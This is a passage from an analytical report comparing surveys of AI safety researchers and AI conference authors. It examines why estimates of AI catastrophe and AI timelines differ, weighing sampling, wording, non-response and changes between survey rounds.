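If those 16 people were a mixture of MIRI staff who averaged 80% and others who averaged 27.8%, about five of them would have to be from MIRI to produce an average of 45%. MIRI staff would then have given ten of the 43 usable answers, and cutting their share to the 2020 level would lower the overall mean from 40% to 29%. If none of the 16 worked at MIRI, the same cut would lower the mean only to 36%. MIRI's larger share therefore accounts for between 4 and 11 of the 17 points that separate the two surveys' overall means.

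The higher figure is correct only if ten of the 17 MIRI staff invited answered, compared with about a third of everyone else. The organiser checked for such a difference and found little sign of it, because MIRI staff were 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. That check leaves out respondents who named no employer. In 2020, 32 of the 75 respondents also left their employer blank, so MIRI's share that year is uncertain too.

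### Other differences in who answered

Besides MIRI's share, the samples also differed in that only the 2021 list of organisations included OpenAI. The six respondents who named OpenAI averaged 21% on the question about intentions, lower than any other group. Leaving them out makes the two samples more alike but widens the gap between their results. With MIRI at its 2020 share, the mean for the organisations on both lists is 32%, compared with 29% when OpenAI is included.

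The 2020 organisers had also invited more policy institutes and smaller groups, many of which did not focus mainly on advanced AI. That could have lowered the earlier result if strategy and governance researchers were less worried than technical ones, as the 2021 answers suggest. On the question about intentions, the median answer was 35% and the mean 42% among the 26 people who described themselves only as technical safety researchers, compared with about 17% and 32% among the ten who described themselves only as governance or strategy researchers.

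Part of this difference comes from MIRI, whose respondents were all technical. Without the respondents who identified themselves as MIRI staff, the technical median is 30%. The survey also had only ten strategists, one of whom answered 95%. Still, the difference is direct evidence for the suspicion that a field with more governance staff will have a lower average estimate, all else equal.

The effect is too small to explain the 2020 result by itself. Reweighting the 2021 answers so that strategists make up half of the sample instead of 28% leaves the median at 30%. Strategists would have to make up about three-quarters of the sample for the median to fall to 18%.

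The 2020 organiser wanted participants who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, while the 2021 organiser asked for anyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done so a lot in the past. The 2021 organiser thought the 2020 rule might admit someone who had spent a day on a careful forecast but worked mainly on another subject, such as biosecurity, and that the 2021 rule might admit alignment researchers who had hardly thought about forecasting. Another reader suggested that the broader 2020 sample contained more people who deferred to what they took to be the expert consensus. If experts softened their estimates in public, these people would have copied the softened estimates.

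### Answer scales, anchoring and the organiser's views

The 2021 organiser thought that the many options below 10% in the 2020 answer list led people to see low answers as normal. Reaching 65% or 80% meant scrolling down three pages on the organiser's screen, though the organiser doubted that the order of the options had much effect.

The meaning of "drastically" may have mattered more. The 2021 questions asked whether the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The organiser meant any large loss, including the loss of a tenth of all reachable galaxies, but some readers thought a catastrophe had to destroy most of humanity's potential, which was the usual meaning in the academic literature. The 2020 survey used the phrase "existential catastrophe". One of its organisers said the two phrases were supposed to mean the same thing, but that "drastically less than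 it could have been" sounds more likely, and that some people in 2020 may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition provided.

Both sides also took seriously the possibility that the 2021 organiser's views had influenced the answers. The organiser worked at MIRI, was known to consider the risk high, and had started the survey after criticising someone else's low estimate on a forum. Respondents who had followed that discussion might have anchored on it, wanted to please the organiser, or been more willing than usual to admit to a high estimate.

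Social pressure may have pushed the 2020 results in the opposite direction. One respondent wrote afterwards that they had felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities because these might make the community look strange, but they gave them anyway. Others with the same worry may have given lower estimates than they believed. This could have happened in 2021 too, but that survey's organiser was publicly known for pessimism, which would have made a high estimate less embarrassing to give.

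The difference in length may also help explain why the surveys' results differ. The 2020 survey was long, with definitions and conditional probabilities for six categories of scenario, whereas the 2021 survey had only two questions. The 2021 organiser thought a shorter form might attract busier people, or those less interested in producing good survey data. Nobody knows whether such people are more worried.

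Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations matters for safety researchers, because nobody has randomly assigned them to the two versions. The organisers of the 2023 conference-author survey randomised the wording, and naming loss of control as the cause raised the share giving at least 10% by only 4 points. A narrower cause alone is therefore unlikely to triple a median. The different description of the outcome and the different answer format are more plausible as the main explanations, along with MIRI's larger share for the mean.

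There is little evidence that individual researchers became much more worried during those nine months. The four organisations on both lists must have employed many of the same people, but both surveys were anonymous, so nobody can link the answers. Two respondents' comments in 2021 hint that views were stable. A technical researcher at OpenAI, who answered 10% and 30%, had worked in the field for about six years and noticed that these estimates had barely moved in the last two years. Another respondent said that one answer was partly anchored on things they had said a year or two before. But a third, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, warned that a few more hours' thought or a change of mood could shift their answers by tens of percentage points. These comments can't settle the matter, but the published numbers are consistent with nobody having changed their mind.

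One question in the 2020 survey asked respondents how their views had changed since their first year in AI safety or governance. 69% said they had lowered their probability for the scenario most associated with the book *Superintelligence*, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. This is rare evidence of how individuals' estimates changed, but it concerns only one scenario and relies on memory. The organisers noted that respondents might have come to think that other catastrophes would happen first, so their total estimate could have stayed the same or risen.

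### A prediction from 2017

The 2021 survey could also test a guess its organiser had made in 2017, after a discussion with a researcher outside MIRI. The guess was that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put more than a 10% chance on a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical safety problems.

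The 2021 survey's question on research was close to that claim. Nineteen technical or strategy researchers said they worked for one of the five organisations, though none named DeepMind, and 11 of the 19 (58%) gave estimates above 10%. Among technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did. The organiser thought the shortfall at least partly reflected "shifts in the field since 2017", but also took it as a reason to doubt the original guess.

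Much of the shortfall may have a simpler explanation. In the spreadsheet, five of the 19 people answered exactly 10%, which counts as a miss when the threshold is "more than 10%". If the prediction had said "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have met it. People who give rough estimates favour round numbers, so when the threshold is a round number, a tiny difference in opinion can greatly change the result. A threshold that few people choose, such as 12%, would be better for tracking such a share over time.

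Nobody surveyed these researchers in 2017, so the result isn't evidence of a trend. The 80% was an insider's impression, and other insiders' impressions have been wrong in the opposite direction. Before the 2021 results came out, one well-informed forum user predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on the research question, but the actual figures were 30% and 20%. The user expected MIRI staff to average 40% and everyone else 7%. Among respondents who named an employer, the averages were 70% and 19%.

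Even if the 80% had been correct in 2017, the figure could have fallen to 58% without anyone becoming less worried. All five MIRI respondents gave more than 10%, but only six of the 14 at the other organisations did, so the percentage would fall if MIRI's share of the field shrank while OpenAI and similar employers grew. The organiser didn't say whether "shifts in the field" meant this change in membership or researchers becoming more hopeful.

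### The 2026 summit and its guest list

The summit respondents' answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

One critic called the exercise an echo chamber, objecting that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, directed them to read memos by prominent members of the same circle, then polled them and presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. They had recommended some memos at the start, but soon ranked memos by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did less well. They also thought many people had answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they lacked complete data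 on this.

The argument about the memos mainly concerned priorities, because several popular memos called for more work on the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. In the survey, 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that problem, and a memo read a few days earlier could easily affect such an answer. The memos seem less likely to have changed many people's overall probability of extinction or disempowerment. Most leaders in this field will have considered that question for years, so who was invited matters more to the result.

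A second critic named five groups that also care about existential risk but don't fit the circle the first critic described: people close to MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and people close to Anthropic. Someone who had attended replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The second critic also complained that a gathering of this size mixes the few people who shape each group's thinking with many who don't, so an average over all of them isn't the view of the field's leaders.

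These groups may differ greatly in how worried they are, so the guest list could easily change the average by several points. Conjecture's 23 respondents averaged 59% on the question about loss of control in 2023. If they had attended the summit and given the same answers, its mean would have been 41% rather than 34%. If a similar number of academics who averaged 5% had attended instead, the mean would have been 26%.

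Another reader argued that people who think human-level AI is far off have less reason to make safety their career, so a room of safety leaders will contain few of them. At the summit, no one gave a date later than 2045 for a 50% chance of AI able to automate over 90% of jobs. Within the group, though, people who expected earlier dates gave only slightly higher estimates of catastrophe. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

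The organisers did not publish how many people they invited or how many attended. They counted only people who agreed to have their answers published, and acknowledged that this added to the bias from the guest list. If people with extreme views were less willing to have them published, even anonymously, the true spread of views at the summit was wider than reported.

### What sampling error allows

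The 2026 answers had a standard deviation of 24.2 points, which measures how far individual answers typically lie from the mean. With 59 respondents, the standard error of the mean was 24.2 ÷ √59, or about 3.2 points. If the 59 had been a random sample from a much larger field, a 95% confidence interval for the field's mean would run from about 28% to 40%.

A comparison with an earlier survey has to allow for the error in both. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap more than about twice that size. The table applies this to the 2026 mean of 34.1%. The 2020 organisers did not publish the spread of answers to their overall question, so the first row assumes it was the same as in 2026.

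| Earlier result | Earlier mean | Change to 2026 | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, whole sample | 23% | +11 points | About 4 |
| 2021, research | 30% | +4 points | 5 |
| 2021, intentions | 40% | −6 points | 5 |
| 2021, intentions, without the five who named MIRI | 35% | −1 point | 5 |
| 2021, intentions, only people who named another employer | 28% | +6 points | 5 |

Only the rise since 2020 is too large to be explained by chance. Chance could explain every difference between 2021 and 2026. Between those years, the average estimate of catastrophe fell by 6 points, stayed the same or rose by 6, depending on which question and which respondents an analyst picks from the same 2021 spreadsheet. These two surveys therefore don't support a claim that safety researchers became more or less worried between 2021 and 2026.

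The rise of 11 points since 2020 is probably not sampling error, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the surveys differed in two ways that would tend to raise the later figure. The 2020 organisers wrote to staff lists that included policy institutes and academic centres, whereas the 2026 respondents had accepted an invitation to an event about existential risk. The 2026 question also counted catastrophes unrelated to AI, and one respondent said that most of their probability came from events such as a nuclear war after the collapse of civilisation.

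The 2026 question had a deadline of 2100, while the 2020 question had none. The deadline probably excluded little of what people at the summit feared, since all of them gave an even chance of very capable AI by 2045, 55 years earlier. Comparing the 2026 mean with the 2020 mean for the next fifty years (12%) would exaggerate the rise.

The size of the increase since 2008 depends almost entirely on the 2008 figure used. The 2026 median was 25%, which is five times the 2008 median for extinction caused by superintelligent AI (5%) but six percentage points above the 2008 median for human extinction from any cause before 2100 (19%). The any-cause question is closer to the one in 2026, which had the same deadline and did not name a cause, but added permanent disempowerment to extinction. That addition alone could easily explain the rise from 19% to 25%. Respondents in 2026 probably had AI in mind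 much more than those in 2008, but neither figure shows how much.

Sampling error also limits what the summit's organisers could learn by repeating their survey. If a new group of 59 people gave answers with a similar spread, the mean would have to change by about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the same 59 people answered both times and the organisers could link their answers, the differences between individuals would largely cancel out. A change of about 4 points would then be enough if the correlation between the two sets of answers were 0.8.

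## Surveys of AI conference authors

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a repeated survey of conference authors by AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who leads the group, has run all four rounds since 2016. The organisers invite people who recently published at named conferences or in named journals, so anyone can work out who was eligible.

### What a named list of venues adds

Survey organisers who take their list of names from published papers can study the people who didn't answer. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them. Afterwards they looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and compared the two groups by gender, region, citations, the year they started their PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Organisers who recruit through internet forums can't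 make this comparison because they don't know who saw the post and didn't respond.

In 2023 the organisers offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. In 2022 AI Impacts varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and saw no systematic difference in response rates. Other parts of the invitation varied too, so this was not a careful experiment, but there was no sign that MIRI's name drew in worried researchers.

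The pool of researchers invited to these surveys has changed in two ways. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors because another survey team was using the other half. This made the sample smaller but didn't bias it. In 2023 they wrote to all the authors they could reach and added four venues, which could have brought in people with different opinions.

### The results since 2016

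| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
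| Respondents who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

In October 2025 AI Impacts still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". It has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle suggests that expected dates moved earlier again, but the announcement gives no medians or dates to add to the table.

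A different mix of respondents could explain part of any change between the 2023 and 2024 results, because the response rate may have fallen. AI Impacts says it contacted tens of thousands of people in 2024. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,580 respondents were at most 8% of them, about half the 2023 response rate.

The forecast date for machines doing every task changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023. The one-year change is too small to interpret. Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 date as 2059, then revised it by the same amount, to 2060, after improving their code and data cleaning.

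The later shift is much too large to explain that way. Among respondents who named the year for a 50% chance, the average wait, excluding the most extreme answers, was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 (confidence interval about 8 to 17 years). ChatGPT was released between the two rounds.

Between 2016 and 2022, forecasts changed in different directions depending on the question. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 26 years later. The occupation question went to only 97 people in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so chance could explain much of the 26-year change. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 also gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in all three surveys.

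The survey asks respondents to assume that machines able to do every task will exist at some point, and then to judge the long-run effect on humanity. Someone who moves the expected arrival of these machines from 2060 to 2047 can therefore consistently give the same probability of an extremely bad outcome, unless they think that having less time to prepare makes one more likely.

### A change that the median missed

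The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If about 50% had given at least 10% in 2022, that year's median would have been 10%, and the 5% in 2023 would have looked like a dramatic fall.

The median is insensitive to changes in opinion because so many respondents choose round numbers. In 2023, 58% gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so about a fifth gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%. The median would stay in that range unless the first share fell by about 8 percentage points or the second rose by about 12.

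The 10-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. This question had 559 respondents in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points. The average probability for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents moved away from both extremes, and the 10-point fall doesn't show that they became optimistic.

Different completion rates may have contributed to the fall. Everyone was supposed to answer this question, but only 76% of respondents (559 people) did in 2022, compared with 97% in 2023. If none of the 179 who did not answer in 2022 would have given at least 10%, that year's share would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall. If they had been half as likely as the others to do so, the share would have been 42%, and the fall 4 points. Nobody knows whether they were less worried. AI Impacts has said that hardly anyone dropped out,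 but that applies to the 2023 survey. In 2022, 27% of respondents did not finish.

Support for safety research rose while the median estimate of the probability of disaster stayed the same. The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority went from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, an increase of about four times the standard error of the difference. Respondents in the later rounds also saw the problem of AI systems doing what people ask for, instead of what they want, as more important and harder to solve. Researchers can come to think a danger deserves more work without thinking it more likely.

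### Did the new venues change the result?

The 2023 survey added four venues: two conferences that cover a broad range of AI topics (AAAI and IJCAI), a third leading machine-learning conference (ICLR) and a journal (JMLR). About 58% of the people who opened the survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the other 42% had published only at the new venues.

Grace and colleagues support their statement that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions by comparing the two groups' expected dates for 38 milestones. The dates for machines doing every task differed by about three months, so the new venues can't explain a 13-year shift. The largest gap was about six years, for the automation of every occupation, where the forecast had come forward by 48 years.

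The detailed comparison doesn't include the probability of extremely bad outcomes. If the new authors alone explained the fall in high estimates, 48% of authors from the original venues would still have given at least 10% in 2023. Because the total was 38%, only 24% of the others could have done so. A difference that large would be hard to reconcile with the organisers' statement that opinions were similar. Anyone can easily check for such a difference because the anonymised answers are public. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open-source code that can be used on the same data.

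Comparing venues within 2023 tests only the effect of changing the sampling frame. It can't show whether the NeurIPS and ICML authors were different people from those in the previous round. There is indirect evidence, however, that turnover was not the main reason the expected dates moved earlier. If 40% of the 2023 respondents had entered the frame since 2022 and nobody else had changed their mind, the newcomers would have to expect these machines roughly 32 years earlier than everyone else to bring the average forward by 13 years. Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on the forecast, although they had this information for only about 200 people.

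Many of these researchers therefore probably changed their minds about dates between 2022 and 2023. The evidence for this is stronger than any from the surveys of safety researchers, because the organisers kept the question the same, measured the effect of the new venues, and repeated the survey before much of the population could have turned over.

In the 2023 survey, more experienced respondents were slightly less likely to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share who did was 58% among all respondents, 54% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51% among those with ten or more, and 48% among those with twenty or more. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference, and they don't give the size of each group, so the pattern could be chance. If it is real, an influx of newcomers would slightly raise the share of worried respondents,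 but that share fell between 2022 and 2023.

### Who answered

People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Neither gap seems to affect the estimate of risk much. The median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia, and 59% of the highly cited authors gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, almost the same share as among everyone else.

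Opinions about AI could bias the results more directly than demographics. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about the technology's risks, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. Because 85% of those invited didn't respond, even a moderate difference in response rates could change the result. For example, if people who would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more were 1.4 times as likely to respond as others, the 58% of respondents who gave such estimates would correspond to about 49% of everyone invited, and the true median would be slightly below 5%.

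AI Impacts acknowledges that safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part. Some have written to check that their colleagues were invited. But only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, an answer AI Impacts would expect from almost any safety researcher.

The median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% both in the whole sample and among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Those respondents are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because they felt strongly about the subject, so their answers are the survey's best evidence that enthusiasts don't account for the 5% figure. The median among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" was 9%, so enthusiasts probably do raise the mean.

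As in Severin Field's survey, the causation could run in either direction. Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result that people may think about a subject because it already concerns them.

### Researchers who refuse

Some critics have refused to take part in the survey, and others have regretted taking part. Refusals can bias the round in which they occur. People who regret taking part still count in that round, but they may skip the next one. If sceptics who answered in 2023 ignored the 2024 invitation, the average estimate of risk would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

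AI Impacts added a link to its 2024 invitations where people could say why they were declining the survey. Twelve people used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely campaigns to slow AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts infers that such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks the true share is lower.

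Even if 10% of non-respondents were objectors, the effect would be small, because they would make up only about 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. If all of them would have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, 53% of the whole list would still give at least 5%. But twelve volunteers are too few to establish the 10% figure, and some people who had no time for the survey might have found time if they had taken its subject seriously.

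People can also leave after seeing what the survey is about. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it (15%) answered nothing. They could see at most three pages of questions without answering, and extinction came up only on the third. AI Impacts argues that if the subject had put many people off, more would have quit at later questions about it, but 95% of those who started in 2023 finished.

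The vague invitation hides the survey's subject less well as the survey becomes better known. The 2016 survey became the 16th most discussed scientific paper of 2017, and each later round has had press coverage, so more researchers now know what "the future of AI progress" means. This could attract worried people and repel sceptics in later rounds, even though the invitation hasn't changed. AI Impacts replies that the median was already 5% in 2016, when few people could have recognised the survey, and that adding venues in 2023 brought in many people who hadn't received it before. Both points are good evidence that the survey's fame didn't create the 5% median, but they are weaker evidence against smaller changes in who responds.

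### Objections to the questions

*AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, objects that the two main forecasts make no sense together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, it is hard to see why they would need until 2116 to be able to do every occupation. The commentary treats the 2047 answer as the better guide to what researchers think, and the 2116 answer as useful only for comparison with other surveys that use similar wording.

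Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the two forecasts. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the question about occupations comes after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The researchers have reported both forecasts in every round and treat the gap as a reason not to rely on the exact dates. Both forecasts did move in the same direction from 2022 to 2023.

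Other critics think the questions steer people towards catastrophe. AI Impacts replies that half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control before the survey had mentioned extinction. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of authors at computational linguistics conferences, which had different organisers and wording. In that survey, 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in its target population took part, so it is more exposed to non-response bias than the 2023 survey.

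Keeping the wording stable prevents its influence on answers from creating a false trend only if the words keep the same meaning. In 2016, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" may have made respondents think of science fiction. By 2023, respondents had read open letters in which prominent researchers warned of extinction. The same words could therefore have brought different outcomes to mind, and there is no way to tell from the survey whether they did.

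### The University College London survey

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of AI researchers that included open-ended questions. It had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the 2023 round of the Expert Survey.

Open-ended questions don't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who would put a 5% chance on extinction if asked may never mention it when invited to describe their worries, because misinformation or job losses come to mind first. If few researchers mentioned extinction unprompted, that wouldn't contradict the Expert Survey's median, but it would be a good reason not to describe the typical AI researcher as preoccupied with extinction. AI Impacts concedes that some of its own respondents wrote about other dangers when they had the chance, and says that in its experience AI researchers often express more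 concern about issues other than extinction.

Grace considers the London survey's methods worse in most relevant ways. Its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for the Expert Survey in 2023. The organisers didn't make clear how they chose whom to invite, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and don't seem to have reported any attempt to measure or reduce non-response bias.

Grace runs the rival survey and has an interest in the comparison, but the criticism of the sampling frame matters for measuring a trend. Outsiders can't repeat the survey on an equivalent sample if they can't tell how the organisers selected people. The response rate is a weaker objection by itself, since a survey with a 4% response rate can be more representative than one with 15%. A low rate mainly makes it more important to know how respondents differed from everyone else.

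In the Expert Survey, a random subset of respondents already answers some questions in their own words. Asking all respondents in every round to name their main worry about AI, before any question mentions extinction, would show whether catastrophe was coming to mind more often.

### A fixed list of venues with changing authors

Surveys that reuse the same venues can still reach different people. The count of safety papers described earlier implies that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted about 2,700 papers in 2019 and 12,200 in 2025. Growth that fast requires many new authors. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest, so about half had probably started in that area after the first survey.

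The comparison between 2016 and 2022 is therefore much less informative about individuals than the one between 2022 and 2023. The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, although a separate 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, of authors at the same two conferences, found 2%. Early authors could have become more worried while less worried newcomers joined them, or the reverse. Support for safety research could likewise have risen through persuasion or through the arrival of younger researchers who had heard about safety as students.

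Most of these authors are not safety researchers. The 2023 survey invited people who had published in 2022, when about 1% of papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences in that count were about safety. The survey's stable median therefore doesn't show that safety researchers' estimates were stable.

By 2026 the safety share had reached 8%, which could create a composition effect in the Expert Survey. Suppose safety authors put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 30% on average and other authors at 8%. If safety authors went from 1% to 8% of respondents, the survey's mean would rise by about 1.5 percentage points without anyone changing their mind, though the median would probably not move.

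The Expert Survey might still reveal something about people close to the safety field. The 10% who had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of very capable machines would be nearly 300 respondents in 2023, several times as many as answered the 2020, 2021 or 2026 surveys of safety researchers. An analyst could compare this subgroup's estimates across rounds that used the same questions. But who belongs to the subgroup depends on how interested respondents are in the subject, so a researcher who became worried and started reading about it would enter the subgroup because of the change the analyst wanted to measure.

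## Studies that asked the same people twice

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI draws a new sample in every round. In 2019 a separate team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first round in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 84 replied and that, after removing unusable answers, the team could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. As far as the team knew, nobody had surveyed the same people twice about AI progress before.

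### Conference authors in 2016 and 2019

The team also surveyed a new sample of people who had published at the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2018. The table shows the year by which each group estimated a 50% chance that AI would match or beat people at nearly all work.

| Comparison | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 2058 | 2060 | 2 years later |
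| 49 matched respondents | 2062 | 2076 | 14 years later |

The 2016 forecast is 2058 here, not the 2061 usually quoted, because Zhang and colleagues used a different method to combine individual answers.

Both conclusions are uncertain, but the table appears to show that people who stayed in the field came to expect human-level AI much later, while newcomers' earlier dates kept the overall forecast almost unchanged.

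The team could not rule out chance as the cause of the 14-year shift when they compared it with the differences produced by randomly reassigning the answers between the two years. Respondents answered in one of two formats. Some gave the probability of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers changed by an amount that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. The others gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and their answers showed no sign of change (p = 0.86). If nobody's views had changed, at least one of two such tests would still give a result as unlikely as the first about 6% of the time.

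Part of the shift may also come from people repeating their earlier answers out of habit. Both formats asked about years from the date of the survey, so a person who answered "40 years" in both 2016 and 2019 moved their forecast from 2056 to 2059 without reconsidering it. Such repetition could account for about three of the 14 years.

The two comparisons also used different definitions. The matched group got the 2016 wording, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fresh sample got a definition under which machines must do almost all economically relevant tasks (over 90%) better than the median person paid to do them. That threshold is easier, so people should expect machines to reach it sooner. If the fresh sample had answered the 2016 question, its date would probably have been later than 2060 and closer to the matched group's.

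Forecasts of narrower milestones are some evidence that the two groups differed. The fresh sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones, and expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller about 25 years sooner. The 41 matched respondents who answered these questions showed no significant change overall, and in one of the two formats their dates moved later. In 2019 the team asked when each milestone would be achieved and made public, rather than when it would be feasible, as in 2016. That change tends to push dates later, so it could explain the matched group's answers but not the fresh sample's. However, the matched group provided fewer than ten pairs of forecasts for each milestone.

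All these results concern timelines. In both years the organisers also asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI, including the probability of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Zhang and colleagues reported the 2019 answers only for the matched and fresh samples combined. The combined median was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016. A matched comparison would show whether individual respondents had lowered their estimates, and the team may still have the data to make one.

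### A monthly panel of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger panel in mid-2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It sends monthly questions to experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Fifty-eight superforecasters also took part.

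Most of the panel's waves cover new topics, so members rarely answer the same question twice. The first repeat came in April and May 2026, when members again judged how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which runs up to 10 and puts credit cards at 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level among people who answered both times.

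| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The matched group had 264 experts and superforecasters. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a point, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a point. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The average is a more sensitive measure because it includes smaller moves, but its rise was also modest compared with the individual changes in both directions, which two separate samples could not have shown.

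In the same answers, the share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. This increase exaggerates how far opinions shifted, because moving a little probability from level 7 to level 8 can change a person's most likely level while hardly changing their average.

The scale measures how large AI's effects will be, not whether they will be good. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Someone who moves from 8 to 9 may have become more worried about catastrophe, more hopeful about medicine, or both.

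In May and June 2026, panel members estimated the probability that AI will be directly responsible for a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The middle row, which makes no assumption about progress, comes from the same institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

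| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are far below the 25% median at the February 2026 summit, but the summit's respondents had gathered to discuss existential risk, while the panel's experts mostly work on other subjects. The summit question also counted permanent disempowerment without mass death. The panel's question, however, includes disasters that kill a tenth of the population, and humanity could recover from many of these.

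The panel's own figures are therefore the only sensible baseline for its later answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 272 AI experts gave an average 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. They answered in late 2025, about half a year before the panel's experts gave a 0.3% chance by 2030. But the earlier survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than the panel's, so treating the two figures as a trend would wrongly suggest that concern had collapsed.

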